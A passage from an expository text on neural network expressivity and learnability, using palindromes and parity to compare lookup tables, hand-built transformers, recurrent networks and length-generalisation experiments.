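The 1989 proofs rely on general theorems of analysis and give little idea of how such a network would work. Sutherland also gives a simpler construction for a function of one number x, between 0 and 1, that never changes more than M times as fast as x. Each hidden unit outputs 0 until x reaches a threshold, and 1 from then on. The thresholds are ε/M apart, and each unit's output weight is the amount by which the function has risen since the previous threshold.

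For g(x) = x² and ε = 0.1, M is 2, so the network needs 20 units, with thresholds at 0, 0.05, 0.10, ..., 0.95. If x is 0.52, the units with thresholds up to 0.50 switch on, and their weights add up to 0.50², or 0.25. The true value is 0.2704, so the error is about 0.02, well below 0.1. The network outputs the stored value for whichever of the 20 intervals contains x, without ever multiplying x by itself.

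*A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, describes a very similar construction as a lookup table. The construction uses pairs of hidden units, one to switch an answer on and one to switch it off. With several inputs, groups of units divide the space into small boxes and store an answer for each box. The palindrome network with one hidden unit per palindrome does much the same thing for bit strings.

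### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't limit the size of the network. If the construction divides each input's range into ten parts, it needs a million boxes for six inputs and 10^20 for twenty. Sutherland notes that this exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that must work for every continuous function. Some network, for example, closely approximates the next bit of a very smart person's reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes. But so does some enormous decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions. That tree would closely resemble Block's table of conversations.

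Some functions can need far smaller networks. According to Sutherland, if a computer can work out a yes-or-no function of bits in T steps, some network of size roughly proportional to T² or less can compute it too. A small network that recognizes palindromes is easy to find. For a 20-bit string, it compares the first and last bits with two hidden units, f(x₁ − x₂₀) and f(x₂₀ − x₁), where f turns negative values into zero. Both units output 0 if the bits match, and one outputs 1 if they differ. Twenty such units cover all ten pairs, and the string is a palindrome exactly when their total is 0. The network that stores each palindrome separately needs 1,024 units.

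These two networks express the same function, but one works like a lookup table and the other compares mirror positions. Block and Levesque cared about this difference, and a theorem about which functions networks can express cannot be used to tell the two networks apart.

The theorem also doesn't show how to find the weights. Finding the weights that best fit a set of examples is NP-hard in general, even for a single hidden unit, so probably no efficient method works in every case. Gradient descent often does well anyway, but the theorem doesn't explain when or why.

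Outside the fixed limits, the network's output can be arbitrarily wrong. The network for x² outputs 0.95², or 0.9025, for every x at or above 0.95. This is accurate enough up to x = 1, but at x = 3 the network still outputs 0.9025 when the right answer is 9.

Finally, because the theorem covers so many functions, it is very weak evidence about any one of them. There are 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, ways to label the 64 six-bit strings "yes" or "no", and a large enough network can express them all. If someone trains a network on 48 of the strings and holds out 16, then 65,536 of those labellings agree with all the training examples, but only one of them is right about all the held-out strings. If the trained network gets the held-out strings right, its design or training must have favoured that labelling over the others. Sutherland makes the related general point that no fixed number of examples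 can guarantee accurate learning when the possible functions are this varied.

### Hahn's limit on the influence of one symbol

Since a feed-forward network takes a fixed number of inputs, the theorem can't settle whether a single network could recognise palindromes of every length. Transformers can take strings of any length, and theorists have proved many results about what they can and cannot express. Some results seem to contradict each other. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) traces the differences to assumptions about details such as attention, positional encodings and numerical precision.

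Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved an early and influential limit. It applies to soft attention, the kind in ordinary transformers. Each position i receives a score sᵢ, and its weight in the average is

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

Every position gets some weight, and the weights add up to 1. If all the scores stay within fixed bounds, no position can keep a large share as the string grows. With scores between −1 and 1, for example, one position in a string of 1,000 symbols can get at most about 0.7% of the weight, and in a string of 10,000, at most about 0.07%.

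Hahn showed that the same holds for the network as a whole. Changing one symbol other than the last moves the final output by at most C/n, where n is the length of the string and C is a constant that depends on the weights but not on n. The proof assumes that none of the network's other components can magnify a small difference by more than a fixed factor.

Parity looks hard for such a network because changing any bit changes the right answer. As strings get longer, the outputs for odd and even strings must get closer together, and Hahn proved that the network's predictions end up no better than guessing when judged by their probabilities. This limits the network's confidence, but it could still be accurate. For example, a network that gives every odd string a 0.5001 probability of being odd, and every even string 0.4999, would classify them all correctly. The same limit applies to a transformer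 that has to tell even-length palindromes from near misses, because changing any one symbol of such a palindrome breaks it.

Hahn proved a stronger result for hard attention, a simplified version in which each attention head (a separate set of attention weights) takes its value from the single highest-scoring position. For any such transformer, fixing a small share of the input bits in the right way draws its attention to them, so the output depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Parity depends on every remaining bit, so no hard-attention transformer of fixed size can compute it at every length.

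This proof doesn't work for palindromes. If the first symbol is 0 and the last is 1, the string isn't a palindrome whatever comes between them, so a network can safely ignore the rest. Hao and colleagues built a two-layer transformer by hand that recognises palindromes using hard attention and only one head in each layer. Given abcca, it finds that the outer pair matches but that b and c do not, and rejects the string. They also showed that every language a hard-attention transformer recognises belongs to AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of connections. AC⁰ excludes parity but includes palindromes, because a circuit can compare all the pairs at once and then check that every pair matched.

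Ordinary transformers use soft attention, so these results do not automatically apply to them. But *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that soft attention can imitate most forms of hard attention using positional encodings or other techniques.

### Transformers for parity

Hahn's limit left open whether a soft-attention transformer could compute parity accurately but with low confidence. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that it could, by choosing the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand.

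Their transformer puts a start marker at position 0, so a string of five bits has n = 6 positions. Let k be the number of 1s. In the first layer, every position takes a plain average over the string and gets k/n, the share of 1s. Hidden units then compare each position's own number with k and leave a mark of size 1/n only at position k, so k is odd exactly when the mark is at an odd position. In the second layer, one attention head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even positions. The network subtracts the even head's result from the odd head's, and the difference is positive exactly when k is odd.

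For 10110, k is 3, so the mark is at position 3 and the odd head picks up more of it. When n is even, the difference is 2 tanh(c)/n² for odd k and −2 tanh(c)/n² for even k, where c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With c = 1, n = 6 and odd k, the difference is about 0.042, which the output layer turns into a probability of 0.511 that the number of 1s is odd. For a string of 999 bits with an odd number of 1s, the probability is about 0.5000004. The answer is still right, but by a very small margin, as Hahn's limit requires. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on random strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no errors.

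Chiang and Cholak could also make the network's outputs confident by using layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed spread. In its original form, this step magnifies even a tiny difference to full size, which breaks Hahn's assumption that the components are smooth. However, all the software that they knew of adds a small constant to prevent division by zero, which limits the magnification.

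The positional encoding in their design depends on the length of the string. It includes i/n, the position as a fraction of the length, so all the encodings change when the string gets longer. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes this dependence with a three-layer transformer. The transformer again finds the position whose number equals the number of 1s, but it then concentrates nearly all its attention there and reads off a mark of +1 for even positions or −1 for odd ones.

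To concentrate attention enough, the network still needs some information about the input's length. Kozachinskiy and Steifer found a way to provide it with fixed positional encodings. If the positions are numbered with successive odd numbers, the average over the first n positions is always n. For example, the average of 1, 3, 5 and 7 is 4. Other choices of numbers can make the average equal any function of the length.

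Because the list of positional numbers is infinite, this also weakens the argument that a transformer with fixed weights can't be a lookup table. Someone could choose the numbers so that the average of the first n is 1 when n is prime and 0 otherwise. A one-layer transformer would then recognise strings of prime length at every length, only because the encoding already specified which lengths are prime. The parity transformer doesn't get its answer from the encoding in this way, since a string's length gives no information about its parity. But a proof that a transformer works at every length is more impressive when the positional encoding is simple.

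Kozachinskiy and Steifer gave no limit on how fast their positional numbers grow. In the four-layer transformer by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, these numbers grow at most polynomially with the input length n, which makes the design more practical. The transformer also works when each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. The same paper uses average sensitivity to prove that one layer cannot compute parity. The average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer can grow only slightly faster than the square root of n, while that of parity is n. Palindromes have very low average sensitivity on long strings, so this argument does not rule out a one-layer transformer that recognizes them.

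A transformer can express much more if it can write out intermediate steps before it answers, as language models do in a "chain of thought", because each step becomes part of the input for the next. *Theory of Neural Language Models* (Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) explains how a transformer can use these steps to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each step records what the machine has just written and which way it has moved along its tape, and attention looks up what was last written at the machine's current position. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If it can grow only logarithmically, they stay within TC⁰, a much smaller class of problems that fixed-depth circuits with majority-vote gates can solve.

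### A palindrome transformer built by hand

*Overcoming Theoretical Limitations of Soft Attention* (Camposampiero, Hilmarsson and colleagues, 2022), a project by four ETH Zurich students for a course on formal language theory, applies Chiang and Cholak's approach to palindromes. Its transformer treats the left half of the string and the reversed right half as binary numbers, subtracts one from the other, and accepts the string if the result is 0. The network that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained in 1986 uses the same kind of subtraction.

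The transformer adds a start marker and an end marker, so a six-bit string has n = 8 positions, numbered from 0 to 7.

1. The positional encoding gives each position i its distance from the start, i, and its distance from the end, n − 1 − i. It also marks whether the position is in the left or the right half.
2. In the first layer, hidden units mark every 1 in the left half and every 1 in the right half. The attention in this layer does nothing.
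3. In the second layer, a "left head" gives position i a weight proportional to 2^i and adds up the weights of the marked 1s in the left half. A "right head" does the same for the right half, with weights proportional to 2^(n − 1 − i).
4. The network subtracts the right head's total from the left head's, and the output unit accepts the string if the difference, s, is exactly 0.

Soft attention can produce powers of 2 because it applies the exponential function to each score. If the score is i times the natural logarithm of 2, its exponential is 2^i. The weights in a head must add up to 1, so the head divides each power of 2 by the sum of all the powers, which is 2^n − 1, or 255 for n = 8.

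For the palindrome 101101, the positions and the powers of 2 that count are as follows.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | end |
| Half | left | left | left | left | right | right | right | right |
| Power of 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The 1s in the left half are at positions 1 and 3, so the left total is 2 + 8 = 10. The 1s in the right half are at positions 4 and 6, so the right total is 8 + 2 = 10. The difference s is (10 − 10)/255 = 0, and the network accepts.

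The near miss 101100 differs only at position 6, which is now 0. The left total is still 10, but the right total falls to 8. The difference is (10 − 8)/255, or about 0.008, so the network rejects the string.

The method works at every length because each power of 2 is larger than all the smaller ones put together (8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1), so mismatches in different places can't cancel out. The program that compares position totals lacks this property, which is why it wrongly accepts 110100. With powers of 2, the left total for that string is 2 + 4 = 6 and the right total is 8, so the transformer rejects it.

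This network is not a lookup table, and in theory its procedure works on strings of any length, as Levesque's criterion requires. But even if the network understands palindromes, the students supplied much of the solution through the positional encoding. The encoding gives each position's distance from both ends and labels which half it is in, so the network doesn't have to work out where the middle is or which positions mirror each other.

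The students tested the transformer at every length from 1 to 200. Its accuracy was perfect up to length 37, then fell to 50%, the same as guessing, by about length 70. Rounding error caused the drop. In a string with 40 positions, a mismatch next to the centre changes s 262,144 times as much as one at the outer ends. Computers usually store such numbers with about seven significant digits, so rounding errors in the large terms can soon outweigh the small ones. The network then accepts some near misses and rejects some palindromes.

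This is a real case of the problem Kripke raised about machines. Here it seems better to say that the network recognises palindromes but makes mistakes on long strings, because the students designed it for that task and their report includes a proof of the method. A trained network with the same record would have no such proof.

More digits would postpone the failure but not prevent it. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), transformers whose numbers have a fixed precision recognise only some of the regular languages, the ones that a device with fixed memory can recognise. Palindromes are not a regular language, so under those assumptions no single transformer recognises them at every length. But a transformer that compares mirror positions directly, like the one by Hao and colleagues, only has to tell the positions apart, so it should handle much longer strings with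 the same number of digits.

The test set consisted of palindromes and near misses, which the students made by changing one bit of a palindrome. It was much harder than random strings, but it allowed a different shortcut. An even-length palindrome always has an even number of 1s, and changing one bit makes the number odd. At even lengths, a network that computed parity would have scored 100% without comparing any positions. The program that compares position totals would have passed too. This matters little for the hand-built network, since the students had a proof that its method was right, but a trained network's perfect score on such a test would not have shown which method it used.

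None of the trained networks did well enough for this to matter. The students trained small standard transformers on strings of a fixed length, between 10 and 1,000 bits, and tested them on strings of the same length. Averaged over 20 runs, accuracy on palindromes stayed close to 50% through 100 passes over the training data. The students tried several positional encodings, including those from their hand-built solutions. Similar networks learned to recognise strings that begin with a 1 and strings that contain exactly one 1, but they did not learn parity.

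This is weak evidence about whether transformers can learn palindromes, because it comes from a 2022 course project that trained very small networks for a fairly short time. Later attempts to train palindrome recognisers used other methods. The project's networks used layer normalisation and an ordinary output unit, whereas the hand-built network has a special output unit that checks whether s is exactly 0. The hand-built network therefore does not prove that the project's networks could express the palindrome function.

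### Why "cannot" is stronger than "can"

A proof that a design cannot express a function covers every setting of its weights, including any that training might find. If the proof's assumptions hold, more data or longer training cannot help. For example, no experiment is needed to show that a one-layer transformer that answers in a single pass cannot learn to compute parity at every length.

Such proofs can also predict failures in practice when their assumptions are realistic. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that a certain kind of fixed-precision transformer recognises only a narrow class of regular languages, which excludes parity. In its experiments, the best trained transformer reached 52.1% accuracy on parity, while LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, reached 100% in every run. The hand-built parity transformers don't contradict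 this theorem, because they rely on numbers of unlimited precision.

But these proofs rule out only computation that is exact, usually for inputs of every length, and they hold only under their own assumptions. Chiang and Cholak computed parity with soft attention, which Hahn's theorem about hard attention doesn't rule out. These proofs also don't show that a network lacks understanding. Fixed precision prevents the students' transformer from recognising every palindrome, but people also make mistakes on long strings, and we don't usually conclude that they don't understand what a palindrome is.

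A proof that a design can express a function establishes much less about any particular network than about the design. Such a proof can refute the claim that no transformer could compute parity or recognise palindromes. However, it only has to give one suitable setting of the weights, and a trained network may have completely different ones. Even a trained network that gives the right answers may use another method. Hao and colleagues' transformer compares pairs and the students' transformer subtracts binary numbers, but neither construction is evidence about which method, if either, training would produce.

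Training can also be slow to find a simple solution. Barcelo and colleagues report an experiment with two easy tasks: copying a string, and producing strings in which every symbol appears twice in a row. Transformers learned each task quickly on its own. When they had to learn both together, with a symbol at the start to indicate the task, copying took about eight times as long to learn. Training on copying first removed most of the delay. The researchers could describe simple transformers for both tasks, and the networks had ample capacity, so the delay must have come from the training process, the data or the network's biases.

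## Training experiments on longer inputs

A network that can express a function may still fail to learn it. Bhattamishra (2026) distinguishes two causes in *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*. There may be too few examples to identify the right function, or enough examples but no practical way to find weights that fit them. Length generalisation adds another difficulty because many functions agree on every short string, and training has to settle on one of them.

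### Why training misses parity

For strings of 999 bits, Chiang and Cholak's hand-built parity transformer outputs about 0.0000015 if the number of 1s is odd and −0.0000015 if it is even. Adding 0.000002 to the output unit's constant would make the network classify every such string as odd.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that something similar holds for any sufficiently wide transformer that computes parity on long strings in a single pass. Let T(x) be the network's output for a string x, with +1 for one answer and −1 for the other. Now change all the weights slightly, in a random direction, and call the new output T′(x). Hahn and Rofin measured the damage by the average of

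(T′(x) − T(x))²

over all strings and all directions. They showed that, for long strings, this average is at least about S/n, where S is the function's average sensitivity and n is the length of the string. This holds however small the change in the weights is, provided that the strings are long enough.

For parity, S is n, so the damage is at least about 1. A network that output 0 for every string, and so gave no answer, would also score 1. For the function that returns the first bit, S is 1, and the bound approaches 0 as strings get longer. The bound also approaches 0 for majority (whether a string has more 1s than 0s), because S grows only like the square root of n.

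For parity, the cause is the limit Hahn found on how much a single symbol can influence the output. To overcome it, the network needs large weights or strong magnification from layer normalisation, and more of either as strings get longer. This also magnifies any small error in the weights.

Correct weights for parity therefore lie in a very narrow valley of the training loss, which gradient descent is unlikely to find. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, the valley became steeper as the training strings got longer for parity, but not for majority. The problem disappears if the network can write out intermediate steps.

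In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied the sensitivity of individual strings as well as the average. They proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly computes a function with some low-sensitivity strings, where changing a single bit rarely changes the answer. They conclude that functions without such strings, including parity, are unlearnable because the weights that compute them occupy a vanishingly small region that random initialization misses.

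Neither result shows that palindromes are hard, since their average sensitivity is very low and most long strings have a sensitivity of zero. Altabaa and colleagues note that the sensitivity theory assumes all strings are equally likely, and that under it a function is hard only if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to length. By that rule palindromes are easy, but so is answering "no" every time. In a fairer test, half the strings might be even-length palindromes and half near misses. Flipping any of a palindrome's n bits changes the answer, as does flipping either of the two mismatched bits in a near miss, so the average sensitivity is n/2 + 1, which grows in proportion to length. Hahn and Rofin's theorem doesn't cover this test, but it is a reason not to expect palindromes to be easy.

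Recurrent networks don't have this trouble with parity, because they can update a single bit at each step. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained them on parity with the bits arriving one at a time. With enough training, the networks suddenly began to generalise perfectly to strings of any length.

### When the training loss favours the wrong network

Recurrent networks can miss a general solution for a different reason. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) studied strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as aaabbb. They built an LSTM by hand that is correct for every n. It adds 1 to a counter for each a, subtracts 1 for each b, and predicts the end of the string when the counter reaches 0.

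Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the same size to predict the next symbol in such strings. They tried 3,360 combinations of settings and random starts, and tested the best network, which was trained on strings with up to 21 a's, on every n up to 1,500. It got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right. It made no errors up to n = 72, but at 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few, because its counter leaked slightly. They had selected this network for its performance on strings with n between 22 and 71, so its errors began just beyond that range.

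To find out whether this was bad luck, Lan and colleagues compared the training losses. The hand-built network and the best trained one had almost the same loss, 0.358. Another trained network fit the training data slightly better, with a loss of 0.357, but reached only 65% accuracy on the test.

Engineers often add a penalty on large weights to the loss, hoping to favour simple solutions. Here the penalty favoured the wrong solutions, because the hand-built network uses weights of 127 and more to keep its gates fully open or fully shut. With the mildest penalty on squared weights that Lan and colleagues tried, the hand-built network's total loss was about 37,200, compared with 42 for the best trained network.

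They got the opposite result when they measured simplicity by the number of bits needed to write the weights as fractions. By this measure, 127 is simpler than 0.617, which is 617/1000. The hand-built network scored 3,920 and the trained one 5,880, where lower is better. Freeborn uses the same idea of compression to separate understanding from memorisation.

Lan and colleagues could search only the weights near a few networks, so a perfect network with small weights might exist elsewhere. Gradient descent also cannot optimize their measure, because it changes in jumps. In earlier work they used an evolutionary search instead, which found networks that were correct at every length for this language and several others. So one training method can find a general solution that another cannot, even when the network's design and the data allow for it.

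### Counting as a way to recognise palindromes

Recurrent networks that count can also learn some palindromes. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, Rodriguez and Wiles (1997) trained a network on a simple palindrome language and analysed how its state changed from step to step. They found that how it counted depended on the symbol it was processing, and that it could copy and store counts for later use. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* extended the analysis to a wider range of languages.

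A network can count like this without a separate unit for each number. For example, it could halve a value in its state at every a and double it at every b, so the value returns to its starting point when the counts match. Rounding limits how high it can count this way.

A network can recognise palindromes of a restricted form by storing counts. For strings such as aabbbbaa, with one run of b's between two runs of a's, it has to store the number of a's in the first run and compare it with the number in the last. Strings with more runs need more stored counts, and a state of fixed size eventually runs out of room. A network that recognises palindromes by counting may therefore have a real procedure, rather than a memorised table or a lucky result, that works for only some palindromes.

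### Reversal and palindromes past length 40

Early studies like these usually tested one design on a few languages, and their methods differed. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) tested several designs on the same 15 tasks, training 20,910 networks in all. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of memory needed to recognise them. The team trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500.

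One task was to output a string in reverse. This is close to recognising palindromes and makes similar demands on memory. Reversal is easier in one respect, because a marker shows where the input ends and the output should begin, while nothing marks the middle of a palindrome.

Delétang and colleagues also tested a recurrent network with a stack, a memory that gives access only to the item added last. It reversed strings perfectly. They examined its memory and found that it pushed each symbol onto the stack until the input ended, then popped them off one by one. Transformers, LSTMs and simple recurrent networks got only about 60% of the symbols right, compared with 50% for guessing. More training data did not help, even though these networks could fit the training strings perfectly.

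Delétang and colleagues suspected that transformers failed on longer strings because of their positional encodings, which take new values there. The values inside the first layer looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150. They tried five kinds of encoding, and none solved the problem. They cautioned that other weights might have worked, but that their training method had not found them.

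*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, published at a 2025 conference, replaced tasks like reversing a string with yes-or-no questions about whether a string belongs to a language. It used 18 languages, including "Unmarked Reversal", the set of even-length palindromes over 0 and 1. Each network had about 64,000 weights and trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols. The test strings had up to 500 symbols.

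The table gives the percentages for both studies. The reversal scores are the best across ten random starts. The average palindrome scores come from networks monitored during training with strings of up to 40 symbols, and the best palindrome scores come from networks monitored with strings of up to 80.

| Design | Reversing strings (Delétang and colleagues) | Even-length palindromes, average | Even-length palindromes, best network |
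|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 62.3 | 58 | 63 |
| Simple recurrent network | 62.0 | 72 | 81 |
| LSTM | 60.9 | 76 | 88 |
| Recurrent network with a stack | 100.0 | not tested | not tested |

A shortcut could match the LSTM's 88%. Half of the test strings were palindromes, about a quarter were random strings, and another quarter were palindromes with a few random edits, each of which inserted, deleted or replaced a symbol. If every edited string had just one edit, two thirds of them would have an odd length, as would half of the random strings. A device that accepted every string of even length would then score about 79%, more than the average for any of the three designs. If it also checked whether the four outermost pairs of symbols matched, it would score about 91%.

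Some of the strings had more than one edit, so these figures are only rough. But a recurrent network has enough memory to track whether the length is even and remember a few symbols from each end, so a score of 88% is no evidence that the LSTM compared the two halves. A test with only even-length palindromes and near misses of the same length would remove this shortcut.

Marking the middle of the string made the task easier. The best transformer reached 87% and the best recurrent networks 95%, though the marker may also have created new shortcuts. On parity, the best recurrent networks of both kinds reached 100% and the best transformer 60%.

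### Predicting which functions extend

A theory based on average sensitivity suggests that palindromes are easy for transformers, but one that deals with length directly suggests that they are hard. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) imagined an idealised learner that has the right answers for all strings up to length n/2. From the transformers that can take strings of up to n symbols, it picks one that fits those answers perfectly and is close to the simplest by a particular measure. They ask whether this transformer will also be right on strings of length between n/2 and n.

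They proved that it will be if n is large enough and a single algorithm with limited use of position computes the function at every length. The algorithm can use repeating patterns of positions, such as odd and even, and short fixed distances, such as "the previous symbol", but it can't use position to pick out a symbol at an arbitrary distance.

To identify such functions, Huang and colleagues used C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs mainly count positions and compare the counts. Majority has a simple program that counts the 1s and 0s and checks which number is larger, but parity has no program. The researchers then trained transformers on 17 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers generalised to the longer strings on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found C-RASP programs, and failed on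 the four for which they had proved that none exists.

A theorem by Huang and colleagues settles whether an algorithm of the permitted kind can recognize palindromes, though they do not discuss palindromes themselves. Suppose Alice has the first half of a string and Bob has the second, and each half has N symbols. If an algorithm of the permitted kind computes a function of the whole string, Alice can send Bob a message from which he can work out the answer, and the length of that message grows only with the logarithm of N.

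No such message is possible for palindromes. If Alice sent the same message for 101 and 100, and Bob's half was 101, he would have to give the same answer for 101101, which is a palindrome, and 100101, which is not. So Alice needs a different message for each of the 2^N possible N-bit first halves, which takes N bits. For a 300-bit string, she has to send 150 bits, as many as her half contains.

The theory therefore gives no guarantee for palindromes. It implies that as palindromes get longer, transformers of this kind would need more layers, more attention heads, larger weights or more precise numbers. This agrees with the transformers' poor scores on even-length palindromes. A symbol's mirror partner may be 1 or 499 positions away, so a rule about fixed distances doesn't work.

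The theory is limited as a forecast because it assumes a perfect fit to all short strings, which real training does not provide, and covers only transformers that learn their positional encodings or have none. The palindrome transformer that the ETH Zurich students built avoids the problem because its encoding includes the distance from the end of the string. A transformer could also sometimes find a symbol's partner by content instead of position. Huang and colleagues found that transformers learned to copy longer strings if no symbol appeared twice, but not if symbols repeated, as they constantly do in strings of 0s and 1s.

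### Designs from 2026

Newer designs have beaten these results on many tasks. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) changes the order in which a network combines symbols. The network merges neighbouring symbols in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on until one summary is left. A string of eight symbols takes three rounds. The network uses the same learned operation in every round.

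The design encourages this operation to be associative, which means that merging a with b and then with c gives the same result as merging a with the combination of b and c. Parity suits this design well because the summary of each piece is one bit, and two odd pieces make an even one. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the network scored 100% on parity at lengths 41 to 500, while transformers scored 49.9%. The network scored 100% on 18 of 21 tasks with regular languages, and at least 99.9% on the other three after training on longer strings.

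Associativity alone was not enough for modular arithmetic. When Pert and colleagues replaced the learned operation with simple addition, which is perfectly associative, the network still solved parity, but its accuracy on modular arithmetic fell from 100% to 32.6%. The network had to learn something about that task that the design did not supply.

This success is unlikely to extend to palindromes. The message argument applies again, because the summary of the first half would have to distinguish every possible first half. A summary of fixed size and precision can't do this for long strings.

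*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) describes a machine whose memory can grow. A small recurrent network, the controller, moves several "clocks", which are counters that return to zero after a fixed number of steps. At each step, the machine records what happens along with the clocks' readings. The controller can retrieve what the machine recorded the last time a clock had its current reading, but it never receives the reading itself.

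To reverse 110, the machine advances a clock by one for each symbol and records 1, 1 and 0 at readings 1, 2 and 3. It then moves the clock backwards and retrieves the symbols at readings 3, 2 and 1, which gives 011. The controller learned these movements from examples of inputs and outputs, without He and Wu programming them.

The machine was trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500, using the 15 tasks from Delétang and colleagues. It solved nine of them, including five, such as reversal and binary addition, that no LSTM or transformer in the comparison solved. Among the runs that fit the training strings, 27 of the machine's 30 generalised to the longer ones, compared with 12 of 19 for LSTMs and none of 19 for transformers. One transformer reversed strings of 40 symbols without error, but its accuracy had fallen to chance by length 50.

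The clocks limit how many steps the machine can track. Each clock consists of rings that advance together but have different numbers of positions. Rings of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions return to the same combination only after 2,310 steps. After training, He and Wu could exchange the rings without changing the controller. With rings of 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions, the limit rose to 15,015, and the machine made no memory errors on the inputs they tested within that limit. With even larger rings, every reversal machine correctly reversed strings of a million symbols.

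Smaller clocks made the machine fail predictably. If a clock has 60 readings and the string has 120 symbols, the first 60 answers should be right and the other 60 should be right half the time by luck, for a total accuracy of 75%. Across several clock sizes and string lengths, measured accuracy differed from these predictions by an average of 0.27 percentage points. The errors came from the memory, while the learned rule stayed the same. This supports describing the machine as reversing strings until it runs out of memory, rather than as correctly computing some stranger function.

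Reversing a string is, again, not quite the same task as recognizing one. But if the machine had extra steps after the end of the string, one clock could return to the start and move forward while another moved backward from the end. The controller would then only need to check whether the two retrieved symbols matched at each step. He and Wu did not try this, so it remains a prediction.

### How much of the rule the design supplies

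He and Wu built the memory and trained only the controller. To reverse a string, the controller has to learn when to move a clock forward and when to move it back. It has to handle only eight different situations, all of which occur in strings of one or two symbols. A critic could reasonably object that the designers supplied most of the solution.

Their own experiments give this objection some support. In one, they blurred the lookup so that it also retrieved records from nearby readings. The machines still fit the training strings, but their accuracy at length 500 fell to between 48% and 71% on tasks that depend on earlier symbols. Both versions trained on the same examples, so the design determined whether the machine continued correctly.

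However, designs differ in how much of a particular rule they supply. The ETH students built most of the palindrome rule into their positional encoding. A stack automatically returns symbols in reverse order. In the tests by Delétang and colleagues, the network with a stack reversed strings perfectly but got only 52.8% of the symbols right when duplicating them. The memory used by He and Wu is more general. The same clocks supported reversal, duplication and addition, and the controller learned different movements for each.

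It also seems too strict to say that built-in memory rules out understanding. Levesque's reader, who adds long numbers with a pamphlet, needs paper to write on, and most people would need it too to check a palindrome of a thousand symbols. Brains may have similar built-in structure. According to He and Wu, their clocks work like certain cells that help animals navigate. They cite evidence that this structure is already present in ten-day-old rats that have not yet explored.

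The objection is stronger when success is meant to show that the network inferred the general rule from its examples. The quindrome rule agrees with "palindrome" up to length 40 and then changes, so a network computing it must detect when a string has passed 40 symbols. He and Wu's controller has no access to the clock readings, which makes such rules harder to compute. If it continued correctly at length 41, that design choice would be part of the reason. Phillips made a similar complaint about Halford and Wilson's model.

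The design does not rule out every alternative, because the controller can do some counting itself. When He and Wu trained machines to add binary numbers using sums of up to ten symbols, the machines learned a rule that gave right answers on those sums but wrong answers on longer ones. He and Wu call this rule a "quus", after Kripke's example. With training sums of up to twenty symbols, the problem almost disappeared, and the machines added 99.2% to 100% of pairs of 100-bit numbers exactly. Reversal needed shorter training examples, and machines trained on strings of at most five symbols could reverse strings of a million symbols.

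He and Wu also found a way to detect some of these rules without longer strings. They gave some controllers an extra input, the number of the current step, and trained them as before. They then raised that number while keeping the strings short, so that a short string had the step numbers of a long one. On reversal, at most 0.05% of the answers changed, and the controllers were still exact at length 500. On modular arithmetic, between 33% and 55% of the answers changed, and accuracy at length 500 fell to between 29% and 67%. The arithmetic controllers had come to depend on the step number, although this did not show in their performance on the training lengths.

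## Training experiments on unseen symbols

Someone who has learned to recognise palindromes from strings of 0s and 1s can tell that 7337 is a palindrome and 7338 is not, because comparing mirror positions works for any symbols. A network might instead have learned separate rules for 0 and 1, such as that a 0 at the start needs a 0 at the end. Both methods could work equally well on longer strings of 0s and 1s, so researchers have also tested networks on symbols that never occurred in training.

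### Marcus's copying experiment

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) trained a feed-forward network with one layer of ten hidden units to copy ten-bit strings. When the training set contained all 1,024 strings, the network learned to copy them. Marcus then trained it only on even binary numbers, which end in 0. Given an odd number, it still output 0 for the last bit. More hidden units, more layers and different learning rates made no difference. In "Relations between Variables", a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) gives a four-bit version in which the network usually outputs 1110 when given 1111.

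The cause is the way gradient descent adjusts the weights. Suppose a hidden unit with value h feeds an output unit with value y, and the right answer for that output unit is t. After each example, the weight between them changes by

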